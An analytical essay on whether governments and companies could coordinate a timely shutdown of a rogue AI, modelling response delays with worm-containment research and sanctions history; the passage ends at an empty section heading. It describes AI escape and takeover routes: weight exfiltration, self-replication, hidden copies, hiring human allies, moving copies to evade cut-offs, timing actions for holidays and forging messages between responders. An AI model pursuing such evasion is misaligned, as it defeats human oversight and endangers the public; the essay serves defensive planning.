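# Can humans organize a joint cut-off of a rogue AI before it is too late?

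## What is the cut-off window, and who would have to act in it?

A rogue AI is an AI system that operates outside human control and in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. This definition is close to the one in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. Loss of control means that such a system is operating and people can regain control only through very great sacrifice, or not at all.

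AI systems today run on machines that people own, power and repair, and people can stop doing so. But the machines may have many owners in many countries, and one owner who shuts down their own machines may achieve nothing. The owners would have to act together, and they could lose the chance to cut off the AI just because organizing takes too long.

### What a running AI needs from people

A trained AI model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers set during training. The file can be copied like any other, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. To act, the model needs compute, which means processors, and the most capable models need a great many specialised AI chips working together. The chips need electricity and cooling, and the model needs a network connection to affect anything outside the building. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) puts the power draw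 of a large data centre at tens to hundreds of megawatts, with swings in load fast enough to cause problems for the grid that supplies it.

Data centers also depend on a chip supply chain. One company dominates the supply of the leading chips and another dominates their manufacture, in plants that depend on other companies for parts, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that a GPU (the usual kind of AI chip) lasts about five to seven years. After that, somebody has to make a replacement, and engineers hold much of the know-how, which they learned from other engineers.

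Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how deeply AI depends on humans in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Lee writes about AI and robotics. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems going, and she would like somebody to map the whole supply chain and count them properly.

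All of this applies to models that need data centres. If capable AI came to need much less hardware, it would depend on physical infrastructure no more than ordinary software does. A dangerous model that ran well on a gaming PC would need little besides mains electricity for the first few years.

### The reassuring argument, and the gap in it

AI Impacts builds an argument on this dependence. It goes roughly like this:

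1. An AI with long-term goals has to keep running for a long time, so it needs power, repairs and new chips for a long time.
2. People provide those things, and no AI can yet provide them for itself.
3. An AI that killed everybody tomorrow would therefore probably doom itself as well.

AI Impacts argues that even a very capable AI would have to practise running power stations and chip plants before doing without us, since otherwise it would stake its future on skills it had never tried. People would notice an AI manufacturing semiconductors much more easily than an AI deceiving them about its aims. It could perhaps persuade or enslave the people who already have the skills, but they are many and live all over the world. One reader commented that the post never looks at the problem from the AI's side and so overlooks partial ways round the obstacles, which seems a fair objection. Still, even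 a resourceful AI would need some time to replace its human suppliers. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, also by Vermeer, lists the ability to carry on without human support among four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity.

As long as a rogue AI needs people, they can stop it by withdrawing their support. This withdrawal is called a cut-off, and it can consist of taking away the computing, power, network access or services that the AI needs to run. The cut-off window is the time from the AI's first act outside human control until a cut-off would no longer stop it.

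The window closes, at the latest, when AI becomes physically self-sufficient, meaning it can maintain its power, chips and machines without human labour. In a January 2026 essay, Ajeya Cotra writes that this would take robots that constantly repair and replace the power stations, buildings and chips just to keep the system from running down. Her own milestone is higher and requires AIs that could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. Forecasts of when AI might become self-sufficient differ by decades.

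But the window can close much earlier than that, because people may be unable to stop an AI that still needs them. Cotra herself finds it plausible that AI systems could take over and stay in control while people still did key physical jobs for them. The Existential Risk Observatory makes the same point in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* with the example of the Netherlands, a country of nine million that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. The group adds that an AI could rob banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire the help it needed. Changes that make an AI harder to cut off later are called entrenchment. They include hidden copies, income, human allies, and essential services that come to rely on the AI.

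Few of Cotra's tens of millions of people could stop an AI quickly. If every miner and chip engineer in the world quit tomorrow, the chips already installed would keep running, many of them for years. People can stop an AI quickly only by withdrawing its electricity, computing time, network connections or accounts. Far fewer people control those, but they work for different companies under different governments. The gap in the reassuring argument is that no single party supplies everything the AI needs, so none can cut off everything alone, and the parties may still be organizing when the window closes.

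### Who holds the switches

The developer, the company that trained the model, knows the model best. It can stop every copy on machines that it runs itself, but it can't stop a copy on somebody else's machine.

A cloud provider, which rents out computers, can close a customer's account and shut down whatever the customer was running, but it may not know that the customer is an AI. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) therefore suggest strict identity checks at cloud firms. They suggest the same checks at online financial services and freelance-work sites such as Upwork, where a rogue AI might earn or spend money, so a payment company might also be able to help cut it off.

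A data-centre operator can disconnect the whole site from both its primary and backup power supplies, or unplug particular chips or servers and leave the rest running, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Disconnecting the whole site is less precise and cuts off every other customer in the building, so it would help a good deal if AI chips did not share a site with systems such as hospital records.

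A grid operator can cut a site's power from outside without the cooperation of anyone inside, although backup generators will keep the site running for a while. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* rates control over electricity as most useful where dangerous AI depends on large, concentrated, visible sites. The grid operator can do little about a copy on a home computer short of blacking out the neighbourhood. Network carriers can block a site's traffic, which isolates a copy but leaves it running.

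Governments own few of these switches, but they can order other people to use them. *The Law of Stop* (2026) collects the rules on who may have an AI system stopped. Under one statute in its table, a minister can ask developers, users and providers to activate an emergency shutdown, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. Such an order generally doesn't apply outside the minister's country. The table also includes non-binding texts. For example, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recommends in its AI principles that people should be able to override and decommission AI systems safely.

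### When one party is enough, and when it isn't

Suppose a company finds a model on its own servers doing things nobody asked for, and no copy has left the building. The staff stop the processes and revoke the model's permissions, and if that fails they cut the power. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) are sceptical of the off switch in general, but they accept that it is often a practical and effective safeguard for a model on known infrastructure. The company may be slow to notice the problem, and its managers may argue over the lost revenue, but they don't have to wait for another organisation. If the company rents the building, it would also have to phone the owner.

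Suppose instead that the AI's weights have been copied out of the developer's systems without authorization, which is called exfiltration. Copies are running on rented servers in Ireland, Brazil and Singapore, and a fourth is running on a few hundred hijacked office computers. The developer has no control over any of them. The Irish cloud provider can shut down the Irish copy in minutes, but this may achieve very little, because each surviving copy can send the file to a new machine and restart there. An AI that can set up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help is self-replicating, and shutting down three of its four copies may only delay it. The same limit applies to the Irish government, however decisively it acts. People have to reach all the copies before the survivors replace those that were shut down, so somebody in Dublin has to convince somebody in Singapore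 to act, and the two have to agree on a time.

That is a joint action, meaning a measure that works only if several governments or companies take it, each under its own authority. Sienicki and Sienicki make the more general point that stopping one instance stops the wider activity only if the other instances depend on it or if people can interrupt those as well. They also insist, I think rightly, that being distributed does not by itself put a system beyond control.

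Joint action also stops helping once the AI has spread too far. Barnett and colleagues contrast a hopeful case, in which the AI has reached only a few data centres that responders can easily find and switch off, with a bleak one, in which many copies run on consumer hardware or on a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). They write that in the bleak case tracking down the copies could be effectively impossible, and that nobody knows whether a shutdown is technically feasible. Prompt agreement between governments would not change that. Coordination therefore matters during the period when the AI has spread too far for any one party to shut it down, but not too far for all of them together. That period may be short or long, and the parties have to agree before it ends.

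In a RAND paper, Vermeer examines three ways the United States might act alone at short notice, which he chose partly because they would not require lengthy coordination with other countries. It could detonate nuclear weapons in space, shut down the global internet, or use specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one. He assumes a much worse situation than four copies on known machines, with an AI that is spreading worldwide and may be able to function without human maintainers. None of the options looks promising. The space detonations would damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse, but covering just the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 of them, and nobody knows how much hardware they would destroy. Other nuclear powers would also take the detonations for a first strike without some communication beforehand, so even this option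 requires some coordination. Vermeer urges governments to coordinate and plan before a crisis.

### What "delay alone" means

Sienicki and Sienicki break an intervention into four steps: detect, understand, decide, intervene. Each takes time, and each needs a name.

- Detection time runs from the AI's first unauthorized act until some person or institution notices that something is wrong.
- Attribution time runs from then until responders know that an AI is responsible, and which one.
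- Coordination delay runs from attribution until enough parties have agreed to act.
- Execution time runs from agreement until the cut-off has taken effect.

The steps can overlap, and an automatic limit can trip before anyone understands what is happening. But when the steps happen in sequence, people succeed only if they complete all four within the window.

After a failure, people could easily blame the wrong stage. If nobody notices the AI until its copies are everywhere, detection failed, however long governments then take to agree. If everyone agrees within an hour but engineers need a month to find the machines, execution was too slow. To isolate the effect of coordination delay, assume that every government and company involved is willing, competent and legally able to act. They would still need time to find out who the others are, share the evidence in a form the others can check,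 and agree which machines to switch off and when.

A fairly clean test of whether delay alone lost the window is to imagine that the parties had settled everything within a minute of learning which AI they were dealing with. If the cut-off would then have worked, but in reality came too late, delay alone was to blame. If it would have failed anyway, there was another cause. Some cases are hard to classify. For example, a ministry that asks for another week to study the logs is merely late if it would agree after reading them, but it is refusing if it is looking for an excuse to say no. Outsiders can hardly tell the difference.

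Refusal, sabotage and evasion are different problems from delay, and may well be bigger ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares AI to Bitcoin, which nobody can shut down for good because so many people have a stake in it, and predicts that some people would similarly resist shutting down an AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that if an AI helped to run power grids or the financial system, switching it off could do enormous damage, which would give even honest officials a reason to refuse. Sabotage would mean that the AI or its allies interfered with the response, for example by forging messages between the parties. Evasion would mean that the AI moved or hid its copies because it saw the cut-off coming. Spreading that would have happened anyway is not evasion, but it helps to set the length of the window.

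The comparison leaves out these three to isolate the effect of delay. The separation is artificial, since somebody may change their mind during a week of meetings, but it is useful because the remedies differ. A list of phone numbers and a plan that everyone had signed in advance could shorten a delay considerably, but neither would do much about a government that had decided to refuse.

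## How can the two speeds be compared?

The four stages and the cut-off window fit into one inequality. Let D be the detection time, A the attribution time, C the coordination delay and E the execution time, and let W be the length of the cut-off window, all in days. If each stage begins when the one before it ends, the whole response takes

R = D + A + C + E

and the responders miss the window when R > W.

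People who guard nuclear material make the same comparison. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a slide deck from Sandia National Laboratories, shows one timeline for a thief and another for the guards. The guards succeed if they respond in less time than the thief still needs after the first alarm. They can arrive too late because the alarm sounded late, the fences and doors didn't delay the thief long enough, or they were slow. Training slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory include an example that counts back from the thief's escape. The guards need 100 seconds to respond. The thief needs 30 seconds to cross the ground in front of the last fence and 10 to get over it, so an alarm at the edge of that ground leaves the guards only 40 seconds.

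These timelines don't include C, because the guards belong to one force and can set off without negotiating with anyone. People facing an AI with copies in several countries would have to negotiate first.

### When coordination delay is decisive

Coordination delay is decisive only when two conditions hold together:

D + A + E ≤ W and D + A + C + E > W

These conditions restate the earlier test, in which we imagined that everyone had agreed at once. Three invented cases show how much can depend on the other stages.

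Suppose the window is 30 days long. Somebody notices after 5 days that something is wrong, responders take 3 more days to work out which AI is responsible, and engineers will need 2 days to shut it down. That leaves 20 days for governments and companies to agree, which is enough time for two weeks of talks but not for four.

Now suppose W = 10, D = 6, A = 3 and E = 0.5. Only half a day remains for agreement, which is perhaps enough for a round of phone calls if the right people are available. Almost any real negotiation would take longer than that, and the cut-off would come too late.

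In the last case, W = 3 and D = 5. The window closed two days before anyone noticed the AI, so coordination made no difference.

A delay can count as decisive even if another improvement would also have prevented the failure. If the talks in the ten-day case take two days, R comes to 11.5 days and the parties miss the window. Instant agreement would have prevented this, but so would noticing the AI a day and a half sooner. Earlier detection may be the easiest way to get more time for talks. If somebody had noticed that AI after three days instead of six, the parties would have had 3.5 days to agree, seven times as long.

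### How the number of parties matters

Suppose N parties start deciding at the same moment, independently of each other, and each takes m days on average. The simplest assumption is that their decision times follow an exponential distribution, which means a party that hasn't answered yet is always as likely to answer in the next hour as it was in the first. With m = 2, half the parties answer within about 1.4 days, and about 3% still haven't answered after a week. Real governments surely don't behave exactly like this, since convening a cabinet takes time, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic easy.

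With ten parties the first answer comes quickly, because any of the ten can supply it. The expected wait is m/10, or 0.2 days. Nine parties remain, so the next answer takes another m/9 on average, the one after that m/8, and so on until a single party remains and takes m all by itself. The expected wait for everybody is therefore

m(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N)

*Slow and Stale Gradients Can Win the Race* (2020) sketches this derivation for computers, because a calculation split among many machines also has to wait for the slow ones. For N = 10 and m = 2, the result is 5.9 days, almost three times what a single party needs. The sum grows slowly as more parties are added, so 20 parties would need 7.2 days and 100 parties would need 10.4.

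The last few parties account for most of the wait. If any 7 of the 10 are enough, there is no need to wait for the last three, and the expected wait falls to 2.2 days. *Rateless Codes for Near-Perfect Load Balancing in Distributed Matrix-Vector Multiplication* (2018) gives the general formula, again for computers. If k of the N parties are enough, the expected wait is m(H_N − H_{N−k}), where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N.

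These are averages, so the actual wait can be longer. Ten parties with an expected wait of 5.9 days will take more than 10 days about one time in fifteen. In the 30-day case, they have 20 days to agree, and all ten would almost certainly do so. In the ten-day case, they have half a day, and the chance that all ten agree by then is about one in 3.6 million. Requiring only seven to agree raises the chance to about one in 600, which is still far too low, so only an agreement made beforehand would help in that case.

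The figures also depend heavily on how the parties decide:

| How ten parties decide, at 2 days each on average | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| All ten must agree, in parallel and independently | 5.9 days |
| Any seven suffice, in parallel and independently | 2.2 days |
| All ten must agree, and all take equally long | 2 days |
| All ten must agree, one after another | 20 days |

Real delays are often correlated. Ten ministries may all be waiting for the same technical report, or it may be Sunday for most of them. *Delay Asymptotics and Bounds for Multi-Task Parallel Jobs* (2017) relies on a theorem that if waiting times are associated, which roughly means that long ones tend to occur together, the longest tends to be no longer than it would be if they were independent. So 5.9 days is a ceiling for the expected wait as long as each party averages 2 days. In the extreme case where all ten take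 equally long, the expected wait is 2 days and a rule of seven saves no time. But if the shared report is late, every party's average goes up and the 5.9-day ceiling no longer holds.

Approval is much slower when the parties wait for one another. A company may refuse to act until its government tells it to, and the government may wait for an ally. The average approval times then add up, to 20 days for ten parties. In the 30-day case, the same parties would almost certainly finish in time if they worked simultaneously, but they have only a 54% chance if they go one after another.

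Sequential approval also gives the plan more chances to fail. *Implementation*, a book summarized by Contemporary Thinkers, counts the points at which somebody had to give clearance in a federal programme in Oakland, California. It calculates that the chance of success falls sharply as clearances multiply, even under near-optimal conditions. For example, if a plan needs ten clearances and each has a 95% chance, the whole plan has about a 60% chance.

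Under a unanimity rule, the decision has to wait for the slowest party. The formula also assumes that every party eventually answers, and if one never does, the wait is endless. In *Too Big to Run?*, Hertz and Leuffen (2011) found that a larger group slows down EU law-making, based on the directives, regulations and decisions that the European Commission proposed between 1976 and 2006. Ordinary legislation is very different from an emergency, so this is some evidence that larger groups would also be slower to agree on a cut-off, but it gives little indication of how much slower.

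Whether seven are enough depends on which seven take part. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated defences against Code-Red, a worm (a program that spreads by itself between computers) that infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours in 2001. They assumed that every participating network blocked the worm two hours after the first infection. When 75% of customer networks took part, the worm could still reach more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines within a day. When only the 40 largest internet providers took part, it reached fewer than 5%, because most traffic between the other networks passes through them.

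But even the 100 largest providers, which covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, could not keep infections below 18% against a worm ten times as fast, however quickly they reacted. In a joint cut-off, three absent parties out of ten might be harmless, or one of them might host the copy of the AI that restarts all the others.

### How waiting enlarges the task

The AI may keep copying itself while the parties talk. If the number of copies doubles every d hours, waiting T hours multiplies it by 2^(T/d).

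If an AI starts with four copies and the number doubles every 12 hours (an invented figure), there are about 84 copies after 2.2 days, the expected wait for seven parties out of ten. After 5.9 days, the expected wait for all ten, there are about 14,000. Waiting for all ten takes less than three times as long, but leaves responders with roughly 170 times as many copies to find.

So C affects E. If engineers can shut down 100 copies a day, 84 copies take less than a day, but 14,000 take 140 days even if the AI stops copying itself. In the test for a decisive delay, E must therefore be the execution time if everyone had agreed at once. Otherwise, E would include delay that the negotiators caused.

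Over long periods the formula gives nonsense. Thirty days at this rate means 60 doublings and more than four quintillion copies, or over 500 million for every person alive. Long before that the AI would run out of suitable machines. Moore and colleagues use the standard model from epidemiology to describe this:

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here i is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and β is the rate at which an infected machine reaches vulnerable ones. While i is small, the factor (1 − i) is close to 1 and growth is exponential. As i approaches 1, fewer machines are left to infect, and growth slows toward zero.

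If only 1,000 machines in the world could run the AI in the example, it would have about 78 copies after 2.2 days, close to the 84 from the simple formula. After 5.9 days it would have about 935 instead of 14,000. This slowdown hardly helps the responders, since it happens only because the AI already holds nearly all the machines it can use. A model that needs a large cluster of chips would run out of usable machines much sooner than one that runs on a home computer. The doubling time would probably also change as easy targets run out or the AI finds money to rent more machines.

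With this kind of growth, a small delay in the response can decide whether containment works. In the Code-Red simulations, a defence that blocked infected machines by address contained the worm if it reacted to each new infection within 20 minutes. With slightly slower reactions, the number of infections shot up because infected machines found new victims before they were blocked. A defence that recognized the worm's code could take up to two hours to react, because one description of the code was enough to block every copy.

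These results assume that every network takes part. The reaction time includes detecting the worm, informing all the participants and activating the block, but not deciding whether to join in. Against a worm ten times as fast, the defenders had to react within 3 minutes with the first method and 18 minutes with the second just to hold infections to 10%.

### Where the model breaks down

Adding up the stages tends to overstate R because the stages can overlap. Lawyers can draft orders while analysts are still reading logs, and governments can start talking before they are sure what they are dealing with. In the ten-day case, the response missed the window because two days of talks came after three days of attribution. If the parties had held the talks during attribution, the response would have taken 9.5 days and succeeded.

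Some parties can also act before attribution. A cloud provider might close an account because of a stolen credit card and never learn that the customer was an AI. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes circuit-breakers, which are automatic interventions like the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge. People set them up in advance, so no one has to agree on whether to trigger them during an incident.

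But Gruetzemacher recommends them mainly for accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow. Against an AI that deliberately resists, the paper recommends escalating step by step, with authorization from a higher level each time. In the model, C might then recur at every step. The paper adds that some incidents could happen faster than people can make decisions.

Nobody would know W during an incident. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a narrow phase in which a capable AI has begun to operate independently but hasn't yet set up redundant infrastructure, but gives no length for it in days. Chance also affects how fast something spreads. Moore and colleagues ran 100 simulations of a worm like Code-Red, and after four hours it had infected 55% of the vulnerable machines on average. To be right in 95 outbreaks out of 100, a defender had to allow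 for 80% of those machines being infected. They advise against designing a defence for the average case, because such a defence would fail regularly. By the same reasoning, R should be shorter than a pessimistic estimate of W.

W also depends on what the responders do. It might lengthen if cloud providers tighten their identity checks in the first hour. A clumsy shutdown of one copy might shorten it, if the AI notices and moves the other copies to different places.

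The AI may also choose when to start. It could wait for the evening before a long holiday, which would lengthen D, A and C, or it could prepare beforehand so that W is short. Nuclear guards have a related problem, and Aragon requires them to detect an intruder in time along every path the intruder might take. Average durations from past crises could therefore make the responders look faster than they would be against an AI that chose when to start.

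Finally, a stage may never end, such as C if nobody has the authority to act, and then there is little point in adding up the days. Sienicki and Sienicki count effective authority among the conditions for intervening, but they caution that their expression for these conditions is not a calibrated index. The same caution applies to R = D + A + C + E.

### When the clock starts

History can supply real values for these stages, but a duration means little unless we know which events mark its start and end. In public health, for example, the 7-1-7 target allows 7 days to detect an outbreak, 1 day to notify the health authorities and 7 more days to complete a list of early response actions. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 41 outbreaks and other health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and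 Uganda.

The median times were 6 days for detection, 0 days for notification and 8 days for response, although the slowest detection took 157 days. The median time from notification to the first action on the list was 0 days. One could therefore truthfully report that these officials typically responded the same day, counting to the first action, or that they took eight days, counting to the completion of the list. Counting from the start of the outbreak, the total is about two weeks, which is only a rough figure because medians don't strictly add up.

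Bochner and colleagues defined the start of an outbreak differently depending on the disease. For a disease new to the area, they used the day the first known patient felt ill, and for one that was always present, the day cases rose above a set level. They also write that earlier studies can't be compared or pooled, because each defined its times differently.

A single total would also hide which stage went wrong. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events in Thailand in 2024 and 2025. Officials met the target for detection in 85% of them, for notification in 73% and for response in 83%, but met all three targets in only half.

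The 7-1-7 target has no separate stage for agreement. Setting up a way to coordinate is just one of the early response actions, so any coordination delay disappears into the response time. For a comparison with the cut-off window it has to be visible, and the historical cases that follow therefore use one rule, with three separate times:

- From event to recognition. The clock starts with the first act or case that the response was about, and stops when responders know what they are dealing with. This covers D and A together, since records often don't allow one to separate them.
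- From recognition to agreement, which corresponds to C. Agreement means that enough parties have committed themselves for the measure to work. A first meeting is too early, and the last signature may be too late.
- From agreement to effect, which corresponds to E. The clock stops when the measure begins to work, even if the underlying problem persists. Gruetzemacher warns, for example, that dormant copies of an AI could restart once people relax a cut-off.

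Suppose malware starts spreading on 1 March. A bank notices odd traffic on 20 March, analysts identify the malware on the 25th, the main network companies agree on the 28th to block it, and the block works from the 29th. A journalist could call this a four-week, nine-day or one-day response, depending on which date the count starts from. The rule divides it into 24 days to recognition, 3 days to agreement and 1 day to effect, and counts only the 3 days as coordination delay (C). If the records don't show when the companies agreed, the last two periods can only be measured together, as 4 days, which is an upper limit for C.

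## How long have governments taken to agree on sanctions?

Sanctions work much like a cut-off. Each government stops its own banks, ports and companies from dealing with a target, and the target may evade the sanctions if enough countries don't take part. Sanctions are also well documented, since most of the steps are dated legal acts.

The table lists legal and practical effect separately because a ban can be in force for months before it stops anything. The numbers in brackets are days since the triggering event.

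| Measure | Triggering event | Agreement | Legal effect | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN embargo on Iraq | Invasion of Kuwait, 2 August 1990 | 6 August (4) | 6 August (4) | Still incomplete on 25 August (23) |
| UN resolution 1718 on North Korea | Nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | 14 October (5) | 14 October (5) | No single date |
| UN resolution 2270 on North Korea | Nuclear test, 6 January 2016 | 2 March (56) | 2 March (56) | No single date |
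| First EU package on Russia in 2022 | Russia recognises two breakaway regions of Ukraine, 21 February 2022 | 22 February (1) | 23 February (2) | No single date |
| Removal of seven Russian banks from SWIFT | Invasion of Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | 1 March (5) | 2 March (6) | 12 March (16) |
| EU ban on Russian crude oil by sea | Invasion of Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | 30 May in principle (95), 3 June formally (99) | 4 June (100) | 5 December (284) |
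| 21st EU package on Russia | None; proposal on 9 June 2026 | 23 July (44 from proposal) | By 24 July | No single date |

Where the last column has no date, the effect depended on many national authorities and companies, and no particular day marks the change.

### Agreement within a week

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the UN Security Council demanded its withdrawal the same day. The Council has 15 members and can bind every UN member state, but any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a resolution. Four days after the invasion, the Council adopted *Security Council resolution 661* (1990) by 13 votes to none, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining. The resolution required all states to stop trading with Iraq and occupied Kuwait and to stop sending them money. It made exceptions for medicine and, in humanitarian circumstances,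 for food. It also overrode contracts that companies had already signed.

The measure was probably quicker to agree on because a ban on nearly everything needs no list of banks or minerals, which leaves less to negotiate. Countries were slower to carry it out than to agree on it. Nineteen days after adopting the ban, the Council was still demanding full and immediate implementation in *Security Council resolution 665* (1990).

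North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days later with *Resolution 1718* (2006). According to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2006), the final meeting took 43 minutes. Japan, which could act alone on its ports and imports, announced a ban on North Korean ships and goods two days after the test.

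The removal of Russian banks from SWIFT shows more of the stages. SWIFT is a Belgian company whose network carries payment messages between banks around the world, so a bank that loses access finds it much harder to deal with foreign banks. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Two days later, in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on further restrictive economic measures* (2022), the leaders of six governments and of the Commission, the EU's executive, committed to removing selected Russian banks.

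That commitment didn't yet bind Swift. Banking Exchange reported in *SWIFT engages with global leaders to restrict Russian banks* that Swift said it would disconnect the banks once it received a legal instruction. The instruction had to come from EU law, and EU sanctions need the agreement of every member state. Enough parties had therefore committed only on 1 March, when EU governments adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345* (2022). The coordination delay was five days, or two if the leaders' statement is considered to have settled the matter.

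The regulation banned messaging services to seven banks from 12 March, and Swift disconnected them that day (Swift, 2022). Carrying out the cut-off therefore took 11 days, more than twice as long as agreeing on it. Two later bans also took 11 days to carry out. On 9 March the EU adopted a ban on three Belarusian banks, which Swift disconnected on 20 March. The EU adopted another ban on 3 June, and the disconnections followed on 14 June. The repeated interval suggests that governments were giving notice, since a technical obstacle would be unlikely to take exactly 11 days each time. Daily Sabah's *Europe cuts 7 Russian banks off SWIFT system* describes the first interval as ten days for the banks to wind down their operations.

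The quick agreement also covered only part of the banking system. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was not on the first list and did not lose access until June, 110 days after the invasion. Anyone who needed all the banks cut off would have to measure the delay to the later date.

### The preparation that the dates leave out

Before the North Korean test, the Security Council had condemned the country's missile launches in July 2006 and warned it on 6 October against a nuclear test. John Bolton, the American ambassador, told the Council that his government had advised other members three months earlier to prepare for further action. He said that for the trade bans, the United States would rely partly on lists of sensitive goods that groups of exporting countries had already drawn up. Bolton had an interest in making American diplomacy look far-sighted, but the Japanese ambassador also described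 the July resolution and the October warning. The Council therefore took five days to finish a response that some of its members had been considering since the summer.

The same goes for the EU in 2022. Russian troops had been gathering near Ukraine for months, and on 16 December 2021 EU leaders publicly warned Russia that an attack would bring severe consequences, including sanctions coordinated with partners. When Russia recognised Ukraine's two breakaway regions on 21 February, EU foreign ministers agreed on a first package within a day. The EU adopted it on 23 February, the day before the full invasion. The package included asset freezes on hundreds of Russian members of parliament who had voted for the recognition.

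The EU also had eight years of legal groundwork. The SWIFT regulation is four pages long in the EU's Official Journal, including its list of banks, because it mostly inserts new articles into a regulation the EU adopted in July 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. The drafters didn't have to set up a sanctions system or define its basic terms. They also didn't have to search the whole banking sector for targets, since the seven banks were already under sanctions from the EU or its partners. A senior EU official quoted by Daily Sabah said the EU chose them for their links to the Russian state.

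The first package took two days counted from Russia's recognition of the regions, or 69 days counted from the leaders' warning in December. For much of those 69 days, governments were waiting to see what Russia would do, and the public dates don't show how many days went into drafting. Two days is therefore too low an estimate for an unprepared group, and 69 is too high. The Iraqi case gives a better idea of how fast an unprepared group can move, since the invasion surprised most governments. Resolution 661 refers to only one earlier decision on the crisis, made four days before.

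Preparation didn't guarantee speed either. By 2016 the Council had adopted four sanctions resolutions on North Korea, so it had far more to build on than ten years earlier. It still took 56 days to respond to the January test. North Korea launched a rocket on 7 February, during the talks, and another 24 days passed before the vote.

Two of the Security Council's 15 members probably accounted for most of the eight weeks, and the rest got the sanctions text late, so the number of members hardly explains the delay. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2016) records that Ukraine's ambassador thanked the United States and China for drafting the text. Malaysia's ambassador complained that he would have preferred ample time to consider it rather than face a fait accompli.

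The new measures also required more of China, North Korea's neighbour. In 2006 China voted for sanctions but said it did not approve of inspecting cargo to and from North Korea. The 2016 resolution required all states to inspect that cargo and restricted trade in coal, iron and aviation fuel.

### Unanimity, and what it costs

An EU sanctions package usually starts with a proposal from the Commission and the EU's foreign-policy chief. The member states' ambassadors negotiate the text, and heads of government may step in if the ambassadors cannot agree. The Council of the EU, made up of ministers from all the member states, then adopts the text, which becomes law after publication in the Official Journal. Any of the 27 governments can block the package.

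The Commission proposed the oil embargo on 4 May 2022, 69 days into the war, and the EU took another 30 days to adopt it. DW's *European Commission calls for new Russia sanctions* (2022) reported that the proposal covered all Russian oil, delivered by ship or pipeline, and that some eastern member states were resisting. On 30 May the leaders agreed in principle on a narrower ban. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in her *Opening remarks* (2022) after the summit that it would cover almost 90% of Russian oil imports by the end of the year. The ban left out pipeline oil at Hungary's request, according to Agence Europe's *EU sanctions on Russian oil ships enter into force*. Agence Europe's *EU formally adopts its sixth sanctions package* records that ambassadors approved the package on 2 June and the Council adopted it the next day.

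The leaders took 26 of the 30 days from proposal to adoption to reach a bargain, and the legal steps took the other four. The need for unanimity also weakened the ban. *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/879* (2022) let Bulgaria go on importing Russian oil by sea until the end of 2024 and let Croatia import one refinery product until the end of 2023. It also gave Czechia extra time to buy fuel that refineries in other member states had made from pipeline oil. To prevent evasion, the regulation forbade countries to resell the pipeline crude and required them to mark it as not for export.

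An oil embargo can still work with exemptions like these, because Russia loses most of its European sales anyway. But a cut-off may fail if even one country is exempt, because a copy still running there could restart the ones shut down elsewhere.

Later packages have usually taken more than a month. The Commission proposed the 18th on 10 June 2025, and the Council adopted it 38 days later, on 18 July. The 19th took 34 days, from 19 September to 23 October. The 21st took 44 days, from 9 June to 23 July 2026, according to Politis' *EU agrees 21st sanctions package against Russia* (2026). Objections from member states held it up, according to Fatimah's *EU agrees on new round of sanctions against Russia* (2026). Euronews' *EU goes after Russia's banks, soldiers and athletes in new sanctions package* (2026) covers another proposal, made on 23 November. A week earlier, the Ukrainian agency UNN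 (2026) had reported that ministers planned to agree on the 22nd package by Christmas.

None of these packages was a response to a sudden event, and EU governments may feel little urgency in the fifth year of a war. They can also impose sanctions between packages, as they did on 16 November 2026, when the Council sanctioned 113 more people and organisations, according to the Council of the EU's *Ukraine* (2026).

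The 20th package is the most useful for separating delay from refusal. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, opposed it, and the objections ended only after a change of leadership in Budapest (News, *EU adopts new sanctions package against Russia, targets energy, finance, defense sectors*, 2026). Ambassadors then approved the package, and the Council adopted it the next day, 23 April 2026, according to the Romanian agency Mediafax. The weeks lost to Hungary's veto count as refusal, so they don't belong in C.

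The EU's oil embargo and its 20th sanctions package each took about a day to go from the ambassadors' approval to final adoption. That is how long the EU takes when every government is willing and has already read the text. Willing governments facing something new would also have to write the text, and these cases don't show how long that takes when nobody is bargaining.

### Slow effects after a quick signature

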